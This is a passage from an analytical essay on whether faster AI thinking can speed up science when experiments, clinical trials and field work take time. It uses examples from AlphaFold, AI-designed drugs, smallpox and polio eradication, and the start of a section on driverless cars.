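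This answers Chollet, but it doesn't remove the planner's problem. Suppose there are 12 million coins, one for each Soviet product, and each has its own bias. The rule fits on one line and works for all of them, but it still needs about 200 tosses of each coin, or 2.4 billion in all, to estimate each bias to within about three percentage points. A more intelligent observer could manage with far fewer if the coins were related, for example if all those from the same mint were bent the same way. Real shops and factories are related in many such ways, so a superintelligence that knew Moscow well could guess most of what a bakery in Smolensk needs, though not that the bakery's oven broke down this morning.

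## New medicines: thinking compared with testing

Medicine is a hard test for what Kevin Kelly calls thinkism, the belief that intelligence alone is enough to solve problems. A planner can find out why a bakery ran out of bread by telephoning the baker, but researchers who want to know whether a pill prevents heart attacks have to give it to thousands of people and wait for years.

Kelly introduced the word in 2008 in *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog, The Technium. He mocked a story told by believers in the Singularity, a predicted time when ever smarter machines make progress explosively fast. In the story, an AI smarter than any human appears on the internet and takes over the spare computing power within hours. A few hours later it has solved the protein folding problem, the problem of working out a protein's shape from its chemical make-up. It emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories,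 and two days later a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine for building more advanced machines. Kelly predicted that "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared.

Kelly argued that the story confuses intelligence with work. Nobody can discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about every existing paper, because the papers don't contain enough data. Getting more data takes experiments on living things, and faster thinking doesn't speed up cell growth. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a collider to learn anything new about subatomic particles. A simulation can run at any speed, but somebody has to check it against the slow process it imitates. Kelly's essay is a version of the detail claim, but it doesn't dispute the novelty claim, since he expected AI to speed science up and to ask questions no human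 would ask.

A later post, The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy*, adds that persistent or imaginative scientists often succeed where the smartest fail. That is a weaker argument against machines, because they can be persistent too. Claude kept working through 650 failed ideas about the zeta function.

*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply on a futurist blog, points out that people have often had everything they needed for a discovery centuries before they made it. The Romans could have made a hot-air balloon, but the first well-documented one flew in 1783. Polished lenses existed for some two thousand years before anyone built a microscope. Similar discoveries are probably possible today, and a superintelligence should be good at finding them. But testing a new medicine takes much longer than testing a balloon, which an inventor can do in an afternoon.

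The reply also argues that breakthroughs may need less information than we suppose. In one study, half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of 6 by 7 pixels, which takes only about 168 bits to store. But they needed little new information because they already knew what Napoleon looked like. Picking one face out of 4,000 famous ones takes log₂ 4,000 ≈ 12 bits, and even a very crude picture can supply that. Somebody who had never seen a portrait of Napoleon could not have drawn one from 42 grey squares. The program that solved most of the protein folding problem also needed little new information because it had already stored so much.

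### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually several hundred long, made from 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Around 1960 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed that an unfolded protein can return to its shape unaided, so the order of the amino acids must contain the information needed to determine that shape. But predicting the shape from the order is hard, because a chain has so many possible shapes. If each link in a chain of 100 could take only three positions, there would be 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Biologists therefore measured shapes in the laboratory, often by growing a crystal of the protein and firing X-rays at it. Measuring a single protein could take months or years.

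Since 1994 researchers have held a contest every two years, called CASP, in predicting the shapes of proteins. The organisers use proteins whose shapes somebody has just measured but not yet published, so no one can look up the answer. They score a prediction by the percentage of amino acids it puts within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions, averaged over the four distances. An ångström is roughly the width of an atom. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4, and scientists regard anything above about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement. Its typical error along the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, compared with 2.8 for the next best team.

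AlphaFold starts by searching databases for similar proteins in other species. Suppose the 30th and 85th amino acids touch in the folded protein. If a mutation makes one larger, the protein may keep working only if the other becomes smaller. Across thousands of species, the two therefore tend to change together, which is a clue that they are close to each other.

A neural network collects such clues in a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, and revises the table many times. The network's design helps it keep the entries consistent. For example, if amino acid A is close to B and B is close to C, then A and C can't be far apart. Another part of the network uses the table to place each amino acid in space. The program then feeds the result back through the network a few times and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

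The network learned to do this from about 170,000 measured structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven structures. It also learned from its own more confident predictions for proteins whose structures nobody had measured. Training took about eleven days, after biologists had spent 49 years filling the archive. The archive's managers estimate that replacing one structure would cost about $100,000, which comes to $17 billion for all 170,000.

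AlphaFold is an ingenious shortcut that relies on a large store of detail. It predicts a protein's structure without simulating the physics of folding and, for most purposes, without months of laboratory work. DeepMind has released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, about a thousand times the number whose structures people had measured. But AlphaFold depends on those measured structures and on protein sequences from other species, which record the results of vast numbers of evolutionary trials. Its accuracy drops sharply when it finds fewer than about 30 related sequences. The method was only partly new. Biologists had known since the 1990s that amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as it evolves, and other teams had already used neural networks, but few expected such accuracy so soon.

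Kelly was about half right. The archive contained a general answer that no human had managed to extract, so thinking harder about old data achieved a great deal, and a program now predicts most protein shapes in minutes. But in 1971 there were only seven structures to learn from, and no mind could have found the answer this way. The rest of the story he mocked has not happened, and nobody has received a self-assembling factory. Programs such as AlphaProteo can now design new proteins that stick to a chosen target, but laboratories still have to make and test them.

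### One drug from the computer to the clinic

The drug rentosertib shows how much work is left after the computing is finished. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years.

The company's software first chose a target, meaning a protein whose activity the drug would change. As *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story* explains, the software combined measurements from patients' scarred lungs with the text of scientific papers and trial reports. The developers trained it on data up to a certain date and had it predict which targets would matter later. They then filtered the candidates for proteins that a small molecule could block and that were new enough for a patent. The chosen target was an enzyme called TNIK, which,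 according to one of the drug's lead investigators, nobody had linked to fibrosis before.

Another program generated molecules to fit the enzyme TNIK. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* says the molecules had to form hydrogen bonds at one spot on the enzyme and fill a deep pocket beside it with a water-repelling part. The developers report in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that they took about 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing a molecule for further development. This usually takes three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*.

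Then the trials began.

| Stage | Dates | Participants | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I (NCT05154240) | From 2022 | 78 healthy people | Is it safe, and how does the body process it? |
| Phase IIa (NCT05938920) | 2023 to 2024 | 71 patients, for 12 weeks | Is it safe for patients? |
| Phase III (NCT07687459) | September 2026 to about October 2029 | About 320 patients at 47 centres in China, for 52 weeks | Does it slow the loss of lung capacity? |

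Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first Phase III dose of its drug rentosertib on 9 September. The company went ahead because of an encouraging Phase IIa result. After a full breath, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start of the trial, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. McTiernan (2026), in *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*, asks whether a result from 71 people over 12 weeks will hold for 320 people over a year.

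There is good reason to ask. The 71 patients were split into four groups of about 18. Suppose, for illustration, that the change in lung capacity varies from patient to patient with a standard deviation of 180 millilitres. The difference between the averages of two such groups then has a standard error of

180 × √(1/18 + 1/18) = 60 millilitres.

The observed difference of 119 millilitres is about two standard errors, and chance alone sometimes produces a difference close to that size. The highest dose also had the best result of the three, and the best of several results tends to overstate the true effect.

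To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference Δ when the standard deviation is σ, a trial needs about

n = 16σ²/Δ²

patients in each group. For a difference of 120 millilitres, this gives 36 patients per group. For 60 millilitres it gives 144, and for 30 it gives 576. Halving the effect of a drug quadruples the number of patients, so a trial of a mediocre drug is much bigger than a trial of a very good one.

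The company's software started looking for a target in about 2019, and the main results will arrive some ten years later. The computer-aided design took a year and a half of that. The Phase III trial will last 37 months, but each patient takes the drug for only 12. Much of the remaining time goes on finding patients, getting them to one of the 47 centres and checking the data. Better organisation could shorten that part, but not the 12 months of treatment, as long as the trial measures success this way.

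### AI-designed drugs in late 2026

No regulator has yet approved a drug that AI discovered. The website *Number of Diseases Cured by AI* counts 117 candidates developed with the help of AI that had entered human trials by July 2025. In AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, which follows the most advanced candidates, the closest to approval on 18 November 2026 was zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. In two large trials, about 70 per cent of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with about 12 per cent on a placebo. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should decide on it in early 2027.

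How much credit AI deserves for zasocitinib is uncertain. Its discoverers at Nimbus Therapeutics used physical simulations and machine learning together to assess more than 13,000 compounds against a known target. Nimbus's head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma, is in two Phase III trials of 786 people each. AI improved how tightly it binds and how long it works.

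Other candidates have failed. A Verge Genomics drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get past an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Recursion, another prominent AI drug company, has discontinued programmes (Buck, *When Innovation Becomes Narrative*). Isomorphic Labs, which DeepMind's parent company set up to turn AlphaFold's success into medicines, had not given a molecule to anyone by late November 2026.

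Bilodeau reports that AI drugs do better than others in Phase I but may lose this advantage later. The FDA's figures show why that matters. About 70 per cent of all drugs pass Phase I, 33 per cent of those pass Phase II, and 25 to 30 per cent of those pass Phase III. The share that passes all three is about

0.70 × 0.33 × 0.28 ≈ 0.065,

or one in 15. If every drug passed Phase I, the share would rise only to 9 per cent. Doubling the success rate in Phase II, where researchers first see whether a drug seems to help patients, would raise it to 13 per cent.

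AI has so far done little for Phase II. Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, quote a scientific review that calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". The review, *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), distinguishes finding a drug from finding a ligand, which is any molecule that sticks to the target. A ligand can still fail as a drug because it never reaches the diseased organ, it damages the liver, or blocking the target does not help. Current models are good at predicting which molecules stick to which targets because laboratories can measure thousands of these pairs, but they have far fewer examples of what a molecule then does in a human body.

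So the stage before human trials has become shorter. Santoro (2026) argues that the search for molecules was never the costly part of making a medicine or the part most likely to fail. According to notes from a 2026 symposium in SDD Wiki's *AI in Drug Discovery*, a medicine still takes ten years from start to approval, as it has for decades. In an example of the detail claim, one investor told Primack and Rychlewski that AI would probably help with paperwork and statistics but not with opening a trial at hundreds of sites, negotiating with each, and enrolling and monitoring the patients.

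A trial by Moderna and Merck illustrates a different use of AI. AI picks out targets in each cancer patient's tumour, and the companies make a separate vaccine for every patient, to be given with an existing medicine. AI makes it affordable to handle more detail than doctors could before, and the treatment relies on this rather than on a single clever molecule.

### The bottleneck formula

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* admits that fast thinking has limits, and illustrates them with a shopping trip. Someone spends three hours buying groceries, two of them riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel time to 12 minutes, but the whole trip still takes 1.2 hours, which is only 2.5 times as fast. Even with an infinitely fast car, the trip would take the hour spent in the shop.

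In general, if a job takes time T and a fraction f of it becomes s times faster, the new time is

T × (1 − f + f/s).

Speeding up one stage of a process can save at most the time that stage takes, a limit computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Suppose a medicine takes ten years to develop, including four to find a molecule to test. Cutting those four years to 18 months, as Insilico did, reduces the total to 7.5 years. Eliminating them entirely would still leave six years.

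Moderna's Covid vaccine is an extreme case of a medicine that took far less time to design than to test and approve. The company and its government partners settled on the design two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, because they could draw on years of research on related viruses. Regulators authorised the vaccine in December. A superintelligence that designed it in a second would have shortened those eleven months by two days.

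But the formula describes a single project that succeeds, and most drugs fail. If one drug in 15 gets through the trials, companies pay for 14 failures for each success. A mind that could identify in advance half of the candidates as sure to fail would save far more than one that designed them all instantly. Current AI has helped least with predicting which drugs will fail, though this is probably where more intelligence could help medicine most.

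### Amodei's estimate

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and used to work as a biologist, made the best-known attempt to put a number on this in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. To judge what they could do, he borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once every plane has a pilot, more pilots hardly help. Similarly, the benefit of adding intelligence to a task depends on what else the task needs.

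Amodei lists five things that may limit what an intelligent agent can do. One is the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Another is a lack of data, for which he, like Kelly, gives particle physics as an example. A third is intrinsic complexity, since some systems are chaotic or too intricate for anyone to analyze. Humans also impose constraints, such as laws on clinical trials and unwillingness to change their habits. Finally, physical laws limit what anyone can do, however long they have. The other four limits may ease with time, because an intelligent agent can build a bigger accelerator, or find a way to learn from cells in a dish what used to require experiments on animals.

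He guesses that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He argues that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or money. Many could also have come sooner. For example, biologists noticed CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

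CRISPR is weaker evidence than it looks. A cleverer biologist would surely have shortened the 25 years, but a good part of them went on finding things out. Researchers noticed only in 2005 that the odd stretches of bacterial DNA matched viral DNA. In 2007 an experiment with yoghurt bacteria showed that these stretches protect against infection, and working out the machinery took several more years in the laboratory.

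Amodei's best argument is that clinical trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. A typical cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge study to tell whether it is worth taking. The formula for trial size supports him, since testing a drug with three times the effect takes a ninth as many patients. He expects much better drugs to get from start to finish in about a year.

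He also thinks regulators could arguably have approved the Covid vaccines in about two months, but that seems too fast. Volunteers in Moderna's main trial got two doses four weeks apart, and the researchers started counting infections two weeks after the second. Six weeks therefore passed before any infection counted, and then enough people had to fall ill to show a difference. To approve the vaccines in two months, regulators would have had to accept weaker evidence or let researchers infect volunteers on purpose.

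By the bottleneck formula, a job can become ten times faster only if at least nine tenths of it can be sped up. Amodei's estimate therefore implies that unavoidable waiting makes up no more than a tenth of the time progress in biology now takes. Running many projects in parallel would produce more medicines at once, but the same limit would still apply to a chain of discoveries that depend on each other. Amodei thinks most of the major discoveries are independent. His estimate relies on this assumption more than any other, and he offers it as an impression from his own work.

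Some readers think Amodei underestimates the obstacles. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, agrees with much of his essay but sees human failings, institutions and laws as tighter constraints than he does. In *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, Dogum (2026), the editor of a trade journal, is highly doubtful that AI will cure most diseases in the next ten years. Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) makes a more basic objection, which is that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and for most tasks the data needed for practice don't exist until somebody acts in the world. Reed therefore doesn't expect an isolated data centre full of geniuses to cure Alzheimer's disease.

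Reed's argument is strong against the AI in Kelly's story, which thinks first and orders its proteins afterwards. It is weaker against the AI Amodei describes, which designs experiments, directs laboratory robots and tells people what to try next. The disagreement with Amodei is then about how fast the data would come in.

Others think Amodei concedes too much. The AIs he describes are only somewhat smarter than the best humans, and these critics see no reason for progress to stop there. They argue that a civilisation of far greater minds could put more thought into each bottleneck than humanity has put into anything, and could build robots to run many more experiments. As they point out, Amodei can't be confident that there is no way round the bottlenecks, and he says himself that 1,000 years of progress in a decade is possible. But the critics have not identified a way round the slowest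 steps, and more robots don't help when a drug takes a year to show an effect. Amodei expects AI to keep getting smarter, but with less and less effect on biology because other inputs run short.

### Replacing, combining and speeding up tests

The reply to Kelly that deserves most attention is that an intelligent agent would not wait for slow experiments. *Think Twice* proposes running them faster, with less material, many at a time, and choosing them better. It describes a robot that tests 1,536 compounds in one run, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. *If Anyone Builds It* adds other methods. A reasoner may find that old data already contain the answer, as Einstein did with Mercury's orbit. It may find a quicker test that is just as reliable, or run several tests at once and separate the results by reasoning. It can also build something that works whichever theory is true. Engineers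 did this in 1977, when they launched a navigation satellite with a correction for general relativity that they could switch on or off.

Combining samples can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 blood samples contains a virus. A laboratory could find it with ten tests, all done at the same time, instead of a thousand. It would number the samples from 1 to 1,000 and write each number in binary, which takes ten digits. It would then mix ten pools, the first with a drop of every sample whose last digit is 1, the second with a drop of every sample whose second-last digit is 1, and so on. If only the first and third pools test positive, the number is 0000000101, so the virus is in sample 5. If several samples are infected, the results are ambiguous and the laboratory needs more pools, but usually still far fewer than a thousand.

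Something similar works with patients. In a trial published in 1988, doctors gave 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks aspirin, a clot-dissolving drug, both or neither. Every patient provided evidence about both drugs, so one trial could replace two. In March 2020 British researchers began a trial of several Covid treatments that shared one comparison group, and by June they had shown that a cheap steroid, dexamethasone, saves lives. They relied more on good organisation than on new ideas. They could also get results quickly because Covid patients usually die or recover within weeks. The same design could not have given an answer by June for a slower disease such as lung fibrosis.

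Researchers can test treatments for slow diseases faster by measuring something that stands in for the outcome people care about, but the substitute can badly mislead them. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats after an attack are a sign of danger. When researchers ran a trial, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on a placebo. The doctors' reasoning was sensible, but the drugs' effect on heartbeat was a poor guide to their effect on survival, and only the slow test revealed this. A superintelligence might have predicted the result if somebody had already collected the relevant facts about the heart, but it could hardly have been sure.

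If Anyone Builds It offers the Human Genome Project as evidence that intelligent people can remove bottlenecks. The project began in 1990, with 15 years and $3 billion planned for reading all the DNA in a human cell. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget. In some 15 months, ending in 2000, the scientists went from about a tenth of the sequence to a rough draft of nine tenths. By then they had better machines and far more of them. The supplement instead places most of the work in the project's last two years, but the actual timing illustrates the point equally well.

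Overall, though, the project took 13 years instead of 15, a speedup of only 15 per cent. It also left out about 8 per cent of the genome, mostly long repetitive stretches, which other scientists didn't complete until 2022, using machines that could read longer pieces. The fall in price is better evidence for the supplement. Reading a person's genome now costs a few hundred dollars.

Medicines did not improve nearly as fast. Bender's lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* (2021), cite a 2001 forecast that the number of drug targets would grow at least tenfold. In Decoding Bio's *A conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell, who has studied the productivity of drug research for years, says that sequencing, protein analysis and computational design all became much more efficient while drug research produced less for the same effort. Once reading genes was cheap, the bottleneck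 became knowing which genes matter for a disease and what happens when a drug interferes with them.

The reply to Kelly is therefore strong for experiments on molecules and cells, where robots can run thousands side by side and a mistake does little harm. It also has good support for trials in fast-moving diseases, but is largely untested for slow ones. Ageing is the hardest case, because a trial that waits for people to die of old age would take decades. Amodei hopes for a biomarker, a measurement such as a blood test, that would show within months whether a drug slows ageing. Before relying on it, researchers would have to check it against how long people live, but they could do some of this immediately using stored blood from studies that began decades ago. They could then use a reliable biomarker to test every later drug that works in a similar way.

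## Smallpox and polio: when a simple method is enough

People eradicated smallpox through vaccination, which doctors had known how to do since 1796, so they did not have to wait for a new medicine. In 1967 the disease still infected 10 to 15 million people a year, but just over ten years later it was gone. Smallpox is the only human disease people have eradicated, so it shows how much ingenuity and work one complete solution to a world problem took.

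The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinated the smallpox campaign and in 1988 published a long history of it by Frank Fenner, Donald Henderson and colleagues. According to the chapter *Lessons and Benefits*, smallpox was spreading in 1967 in 31 countries and territories with more than a billion people, and killed perhaps 1.5 million that year. Another chapter, *The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967-1980*, says that eradication was simple in principle but difficult in practice, and involved as many as 150,000 workers at a time. Even counting cases was hard, and that chapter estimates that the 131,776 cases governments reported in 1967 were only about one in a hundred of the real total.

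### Vaccinating everyone

Before 1967 the plan for eradicating smallpox was to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of the population within four or five years, in the belief that the virus would then run out of people to infect. According to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, this figure had no scientific basis. The 1967 programme kept it as a practical target and added a system for finding and stopping outbreaks.

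A little arithmetic shows why 80 per cent might be enough in one place and not in another. Suppose a patient would infect R other people if nobody were immune, and a share v of the population is immune. The patient then infects about

R × (1 − v)

people. If R is 4 and v is 0.8, this comes to 0.8, so each round of cases is smaller than the last and the disease dies out. If people live closer together and R is 6, it comes to 1.2, and smallpox keeps spreading although four people in five are immune.

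Vaccinators also protected fewer people than their records suggested. Parts of India reported enough vaccinations to cover 80 per cent of the population or more, and still had smallpox. Field studies found that the vaccine was often too weak and that vaccinators kept returning to the people who were easiest to reach. The WHO history concludes that mass vaccination alone eliminated smallpox, or probably would have, across South America and most of Africa, but would not have been enough in Bangladesh, India, Indonesia and Pakistan, where people lived much closer together.

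### Eastern Nigeria, 1966 to 1967

In November 1966 the American doctor William Foege and two colleagues were training vaccinators in eastern Nigeria while they waited for vehicles and other supplies. Early in December a missionary told them about smallpox in a small village. They borrowed transport and vaccinated the people in the village and along the nearby roads. *Western and Central Africa* reports that the outbreak ended within four weeks, after 19 cases.

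PRI's The World (2013) reports that Foege chose this method because vaccine was in short supply. The WHO history mentions late vehicles and limited resources, but does not specifically mention a vaccine shortage. In both accounts, the team concentrated on the infected villages because it could not yet vaccinate everyone.

The team then asked missionaries, who had their own radio network, to report other outbreaks. It expected many but heard of only two more in that area, with 14 and 5 cases, and stopped both within three weeks. The small number was surprising, because few people there had been vaccinated since 1950 except near the roads. Smallpox evidently spread more slowly than the experts had thought. In the five months since the first patient had arrived from the north, the virus had reached only a few neighbouring villages.

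Most of the region's other cases were near its northern border, so the team concentrated there. By May 1967 it had recorded 754 cases and 180 deaths. It could find no more cases by the end of June, just before civil war stopped the work. This had taken about six months and 750,000 vaccinations, one for every sixteen of the region's 12 million people.

The result is a little less remarkable than it sounds. The 750,000 included people vaccinated in mass campaigns in the worst-affected towns, as well as contacts of patients. Smallpox was also easier to clear because in most of the region it did not normally persist but kept coming in from the north.

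### Find, vaccinate, repeat

The method became known as surveillance and containment. Health workers first find a patient by asking at clinics, schools and markets whether anyone has seen a person with the typical rash. They isolate the patient, usually at home, and vaccinate the rest of the household and the neighbours. Vaccination can protect even people who have already caught the virus, because in the first few days after exposure it often prevents the disease or makes it milder. The workers then ask where the patient caught smallpox and whom he or she has met since. The answers may lead them to another village, where they do the same, and they continue until they find no new cases.

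As a young man, Foege spent two summers fighting forest fires in the north-western United States. Crews there rarely had water, so they cleared a strip down to bare ground around the fire so that it had nothing left to burn. In *House on Fire* (2011), Foege compares the vaccinated people around a patient to such a strip.

The earlier arithmetic shows how much containment can add. If it prevents a share c of the infections that would otherwise occur, each patient infects

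R × (1 − v) × (1 − c)

people. Take the crowded district where R is 6 and v is 0.8, and suppose that it has 1,000 cases and that a new round of infections follows every two weeks. Without containment, the tenth round has about 6,200 cases. If containment prevents half of the infections, the tenth round has six. The teams can make many mistakes, because preventing slightly more than one infection in six is enough to make the epidemic shrink.

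The method also saved work because smallpox was never everywhere at once. A study in a heavily infected Indian district found that no more than 1 per cent of the villages had smallpox at any one time. If each patient infects the next after about two weeks, an unbroken chain of infection produces at least 25 cases a year. A country with 500 cases a year therefore has at most 20 chains. To eliminate smallpox there, health workers had to break only those chains and could leave most of the population alone.

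### How new was it?

Surveillance and containment was an old idea. PRI's The World traces it to a British proposal of the 1890s, and WHO's plan already included containment as a second stage for countries where mass vaccination had made smallpox rare. Few people expected it to work from the start in places where many people had no immunity. Investigators in Pakistan and southern India reached the same conclusion as Foege at about the same time. The solution was therefore only partly unfamiliar, because competent people had proposed it but most of them would not have relied on it.

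Many officials still doubted the method after they had seen it work. The doctor A. R. Rao used it to stop smallpox in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, but could not persuade the heads of other state programmes to copy it. By 1977, according to the WHO history, a few advisers had gone to the other extreme and considered any mass vaccination campaign heresy, whatever the need.

The evidence from West Africa supports a more moderate view. In 1968 Foege proposed that countries in the region look for outbreaks in September and October, when smallpox was at its lowest, and all except Nigeria agreed. Reported cases rose from 197 in August to 289 in September, because searchers found patients nobody had reported, and then fell to 140 in December. The region's last case occurred in May 1970, about three and a half years after field work began.

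But mass vaccination continued throughout. By the end of 1972, vaccinators had given 153 million doses in a region that had about 110 million people in 1967. Northern Nigeria, where smallpox was worst, relied mainly on its mass campaign. Foege, Donald Millar and Michael Lane made the case for containment in a 1971 paper, *Selective epidemiologic control in smallpox eradication*. Garrison, Morton and Norman, in *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works*, summarise it as showing that selective vaccination was more effective than mass vaccination. The West African results can't show that, because the region used both methods. Henderson, who led the global programme, pointed out in Healio (2013) that many countries had got rid of smallpox by vaccination before 1967, without any surveillance. Lane later wrote, more cautiously, that the change of method made the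 programme succeed faster.

### House by house in India

India was a harder test, with 84,902 of the cases reported in 1967. By 1973 simple containment had cleared smallpox from much of the south but not from the north, where the population was dense and travellers carried the virus over long distances. Local health workers also hid cases because their supervisors treated a case as proof of bad vaccination.

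That autumn the programme began searching the country village by village, and a year later house by house. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980* reports that more than 120,000 health workers took part in each national search, and that the forms and posters for one search used about eight tonnes of paper. The first search found more than 10,000 cases, far more than anyone had expected. Supervisors reported that their staff had visited 90 per cent of the villages, but independent checkers found that they had visited fewer than half. From then on, checkers called at some 3 million households after each search to ask whether a searcher had come.

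Containment became much stricter too. Workers painted a number on every door in an infected village and listed the residents by name before vaccinating them, so nobody could hide. They stayed overnight to reach people who were out during the day. Four guards took turns outside the patient's house, with every door but one nailed shut, and they lost their pay if a supervisor found the house unguarded. Other teams went to every house within 8 to 10 kilometres and could see more than 10,000 people for a single outbreak.

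The extra care made a difference. In 1974, at least a quarter of outbreaks were still producing new cases more than 20 days after containment began. In 1975, only 5 per cent were. India had its last case that year, less than two years after the first national search.

Searchers going from house to house found 62 per cent of the 3,161 outbreaks recorded in India in 1974 and 1975. Investigators following up known cases found another 29 per cent, and members of the public, who could earn a reward, reported 8 per cent. So even with the shortcut, searchers in India had to visit every house, but in most houses they only had to show a picture of the rash and ask a question. They could limit the slow work of listing, guarding and vaccinating to the few places that needed it.

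### The other inventions

The vaccine was the most original part of the solution. In 1796 the English doctor Edward Jenner infected a boy with cowpox, a mild disease of cattle, and showed a few weeks later that the boy could not catch smallpox. Even this idea came partly from local knowledge, since Jenner had heard a milkmaid say that cowpox had protected her.

Later inventions made the vaccine easier to use. Older vaccine spoiled quickly in hot countries. Once laboratories could make good freeze-dried vaccine in quantity, it usually still worked after six months or more without refrigeration. To deliver the vaccine, engineers first developed the jet injector, a gun that forces it through the skin without a needle. A team with jet injectors could vaccinate more than 10,000 people on a good day if everyone came to one place. But according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention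 (CDC), the guns needed repairs that were not always available and did not suit work from house to house. A forked needle, which holds a small drop of vaccine between its two points, suited that work very well. It also used less vaccine, and people needed little training to use it. India and Bangladesh mostly relied on this simpler device.

The campaign still needed persistence. Ethiopia, which had few roads or health workers, had its last outbreak in 1976, and the last person to catch smallpox naturally fell ill in Somalia in October 1977. The campaign cost about $300 million from 1967 to 1979, less than a quarter of what smallpox had cost the world in 1967 alone. For 170 years the world had the vaccine but lacked the organisation, the money and, Foege adds, enough people who believed eradication was possible.

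### Why the method does not work for polio

Containment worked because of several natural features of smallpox. Patients had a rash that any villager could recognise, and they did not infect others before it appeared. Nobody carried the virus for years without knowing it, and it did not persist in animals. It spread mostly through close contact and took 10 to 14 days to pass from one person to the next, so a team that arrived a week late could still contain an outbreak. One vaccination also protected a person for ten years or more.

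The method can fail against a disease that lacks even one of these features. Like smallpox, measles causes a rash and infects only people, but it spreads so fast that containment has not worked against it. Yellow fever has a good vaccine, but the virus also survives in monkeys.

The trouble with polio is that most infected people have no symptoms. *Lessons and Benefits* says that at most one infected person in a thousand becomes paralysed. The usual estimate today is about one in 200 for the type of wild virus that still circulates. At that rate, the chance that 200 infections cause no paralysis at all is

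(1 − 1/200)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

More than a third of outbreaks of that size would therefore leave no paralysed child for a searcher to find. When a child is paralysed, the parents can't say who passed on the virus, because that person probably never felt ill.

| | Smallpox | Polio |
|---|---|---|
| How searchers find it | A rash that villagers recognise | Rare cases of paralysis, confirmed in a laboratory, and tests of sewage |
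| Doses of vaccine needed | One | At least three of the oral vaccine |
| Storage of the vaccine | Survives months without refrigeration | Needs refrigeration almost until use |
| Whom to vaccinate | Mainly people near a patient | Every young child, repeatedly |

Sewage tests can show that poliovirus is in a city, but not which households have it. Vaccinators therefore have to reach nearly every young child in the area several times, then do the same for children born since.

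Vaccination against polio works in most places. When the global campaign began in 1988, polio paralysed about 350,000 people a year, mostly children. Cases caused by wild viruses have since fallen by more than 99 per cent, and two of the three types of wild virus have disappeared. But the campaign was supposed to finish by 2000, and Pakistan and Afghanistan together still reported 99 cases of the remaining type in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. In the worst-affected areas, some parents refuse the vaccine, gunmen have killed vaccinators, and the Afghan authorities have restricted house-to-house visits. Polio is still not eradicated in 2026, as certifying that a wild virus is gone requires at least two years without any sign of it. The campaign has also had to plan for a much smaller budget this year.

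The oral vaccine causes a further problem because it contains a weakened live virus, which can spread where few children are immune and slowly regain the ability to paralyse. In recent years such viruses have paralysed more people than the wild ones. A newer version is less likely to regain that ability, but it doesn't make infected people easier to find. Polio workers therefore still have to go back to every child, whereas smallpox workers could leave most people unvaccinated because they could usually tell where the virus was.

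## Driverless cars: acting in a world of rare situations

A driver has about a second to react when a cyclist swerves and gets no second attempt, whereas polio vaccinators who miss a child can come back next month. Drivers rarely need to predict more than several seconds ahead, so chaos is hardly a problem for them. Driving is hard because they have to respond suitably to every situation that arises, including some that no driver has met before.

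### Matching responses to situations

In the 1950s the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby worked out how many different responses such an agent needs. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, treats the problem as a game. The world moves first by producing a disturbance. The agent sees it and chooses a response, and a table gives the outcome of each combination. One of the book's exercises is about a car whose back wheels are skidding:

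| Disturbance | Response: steer left | Response: steer right |
|---|---|---|
| Tail slides left | Car straightens | Car spins to the right |
| Tail slides right | Car spins to the left | Car straightens |

A driver can always straighten a skidding car by noticing which way the tail is moving and steering to match, but a driver who only steers left will straighten the car if the tail moves one way and spin it if the tail moves the other.

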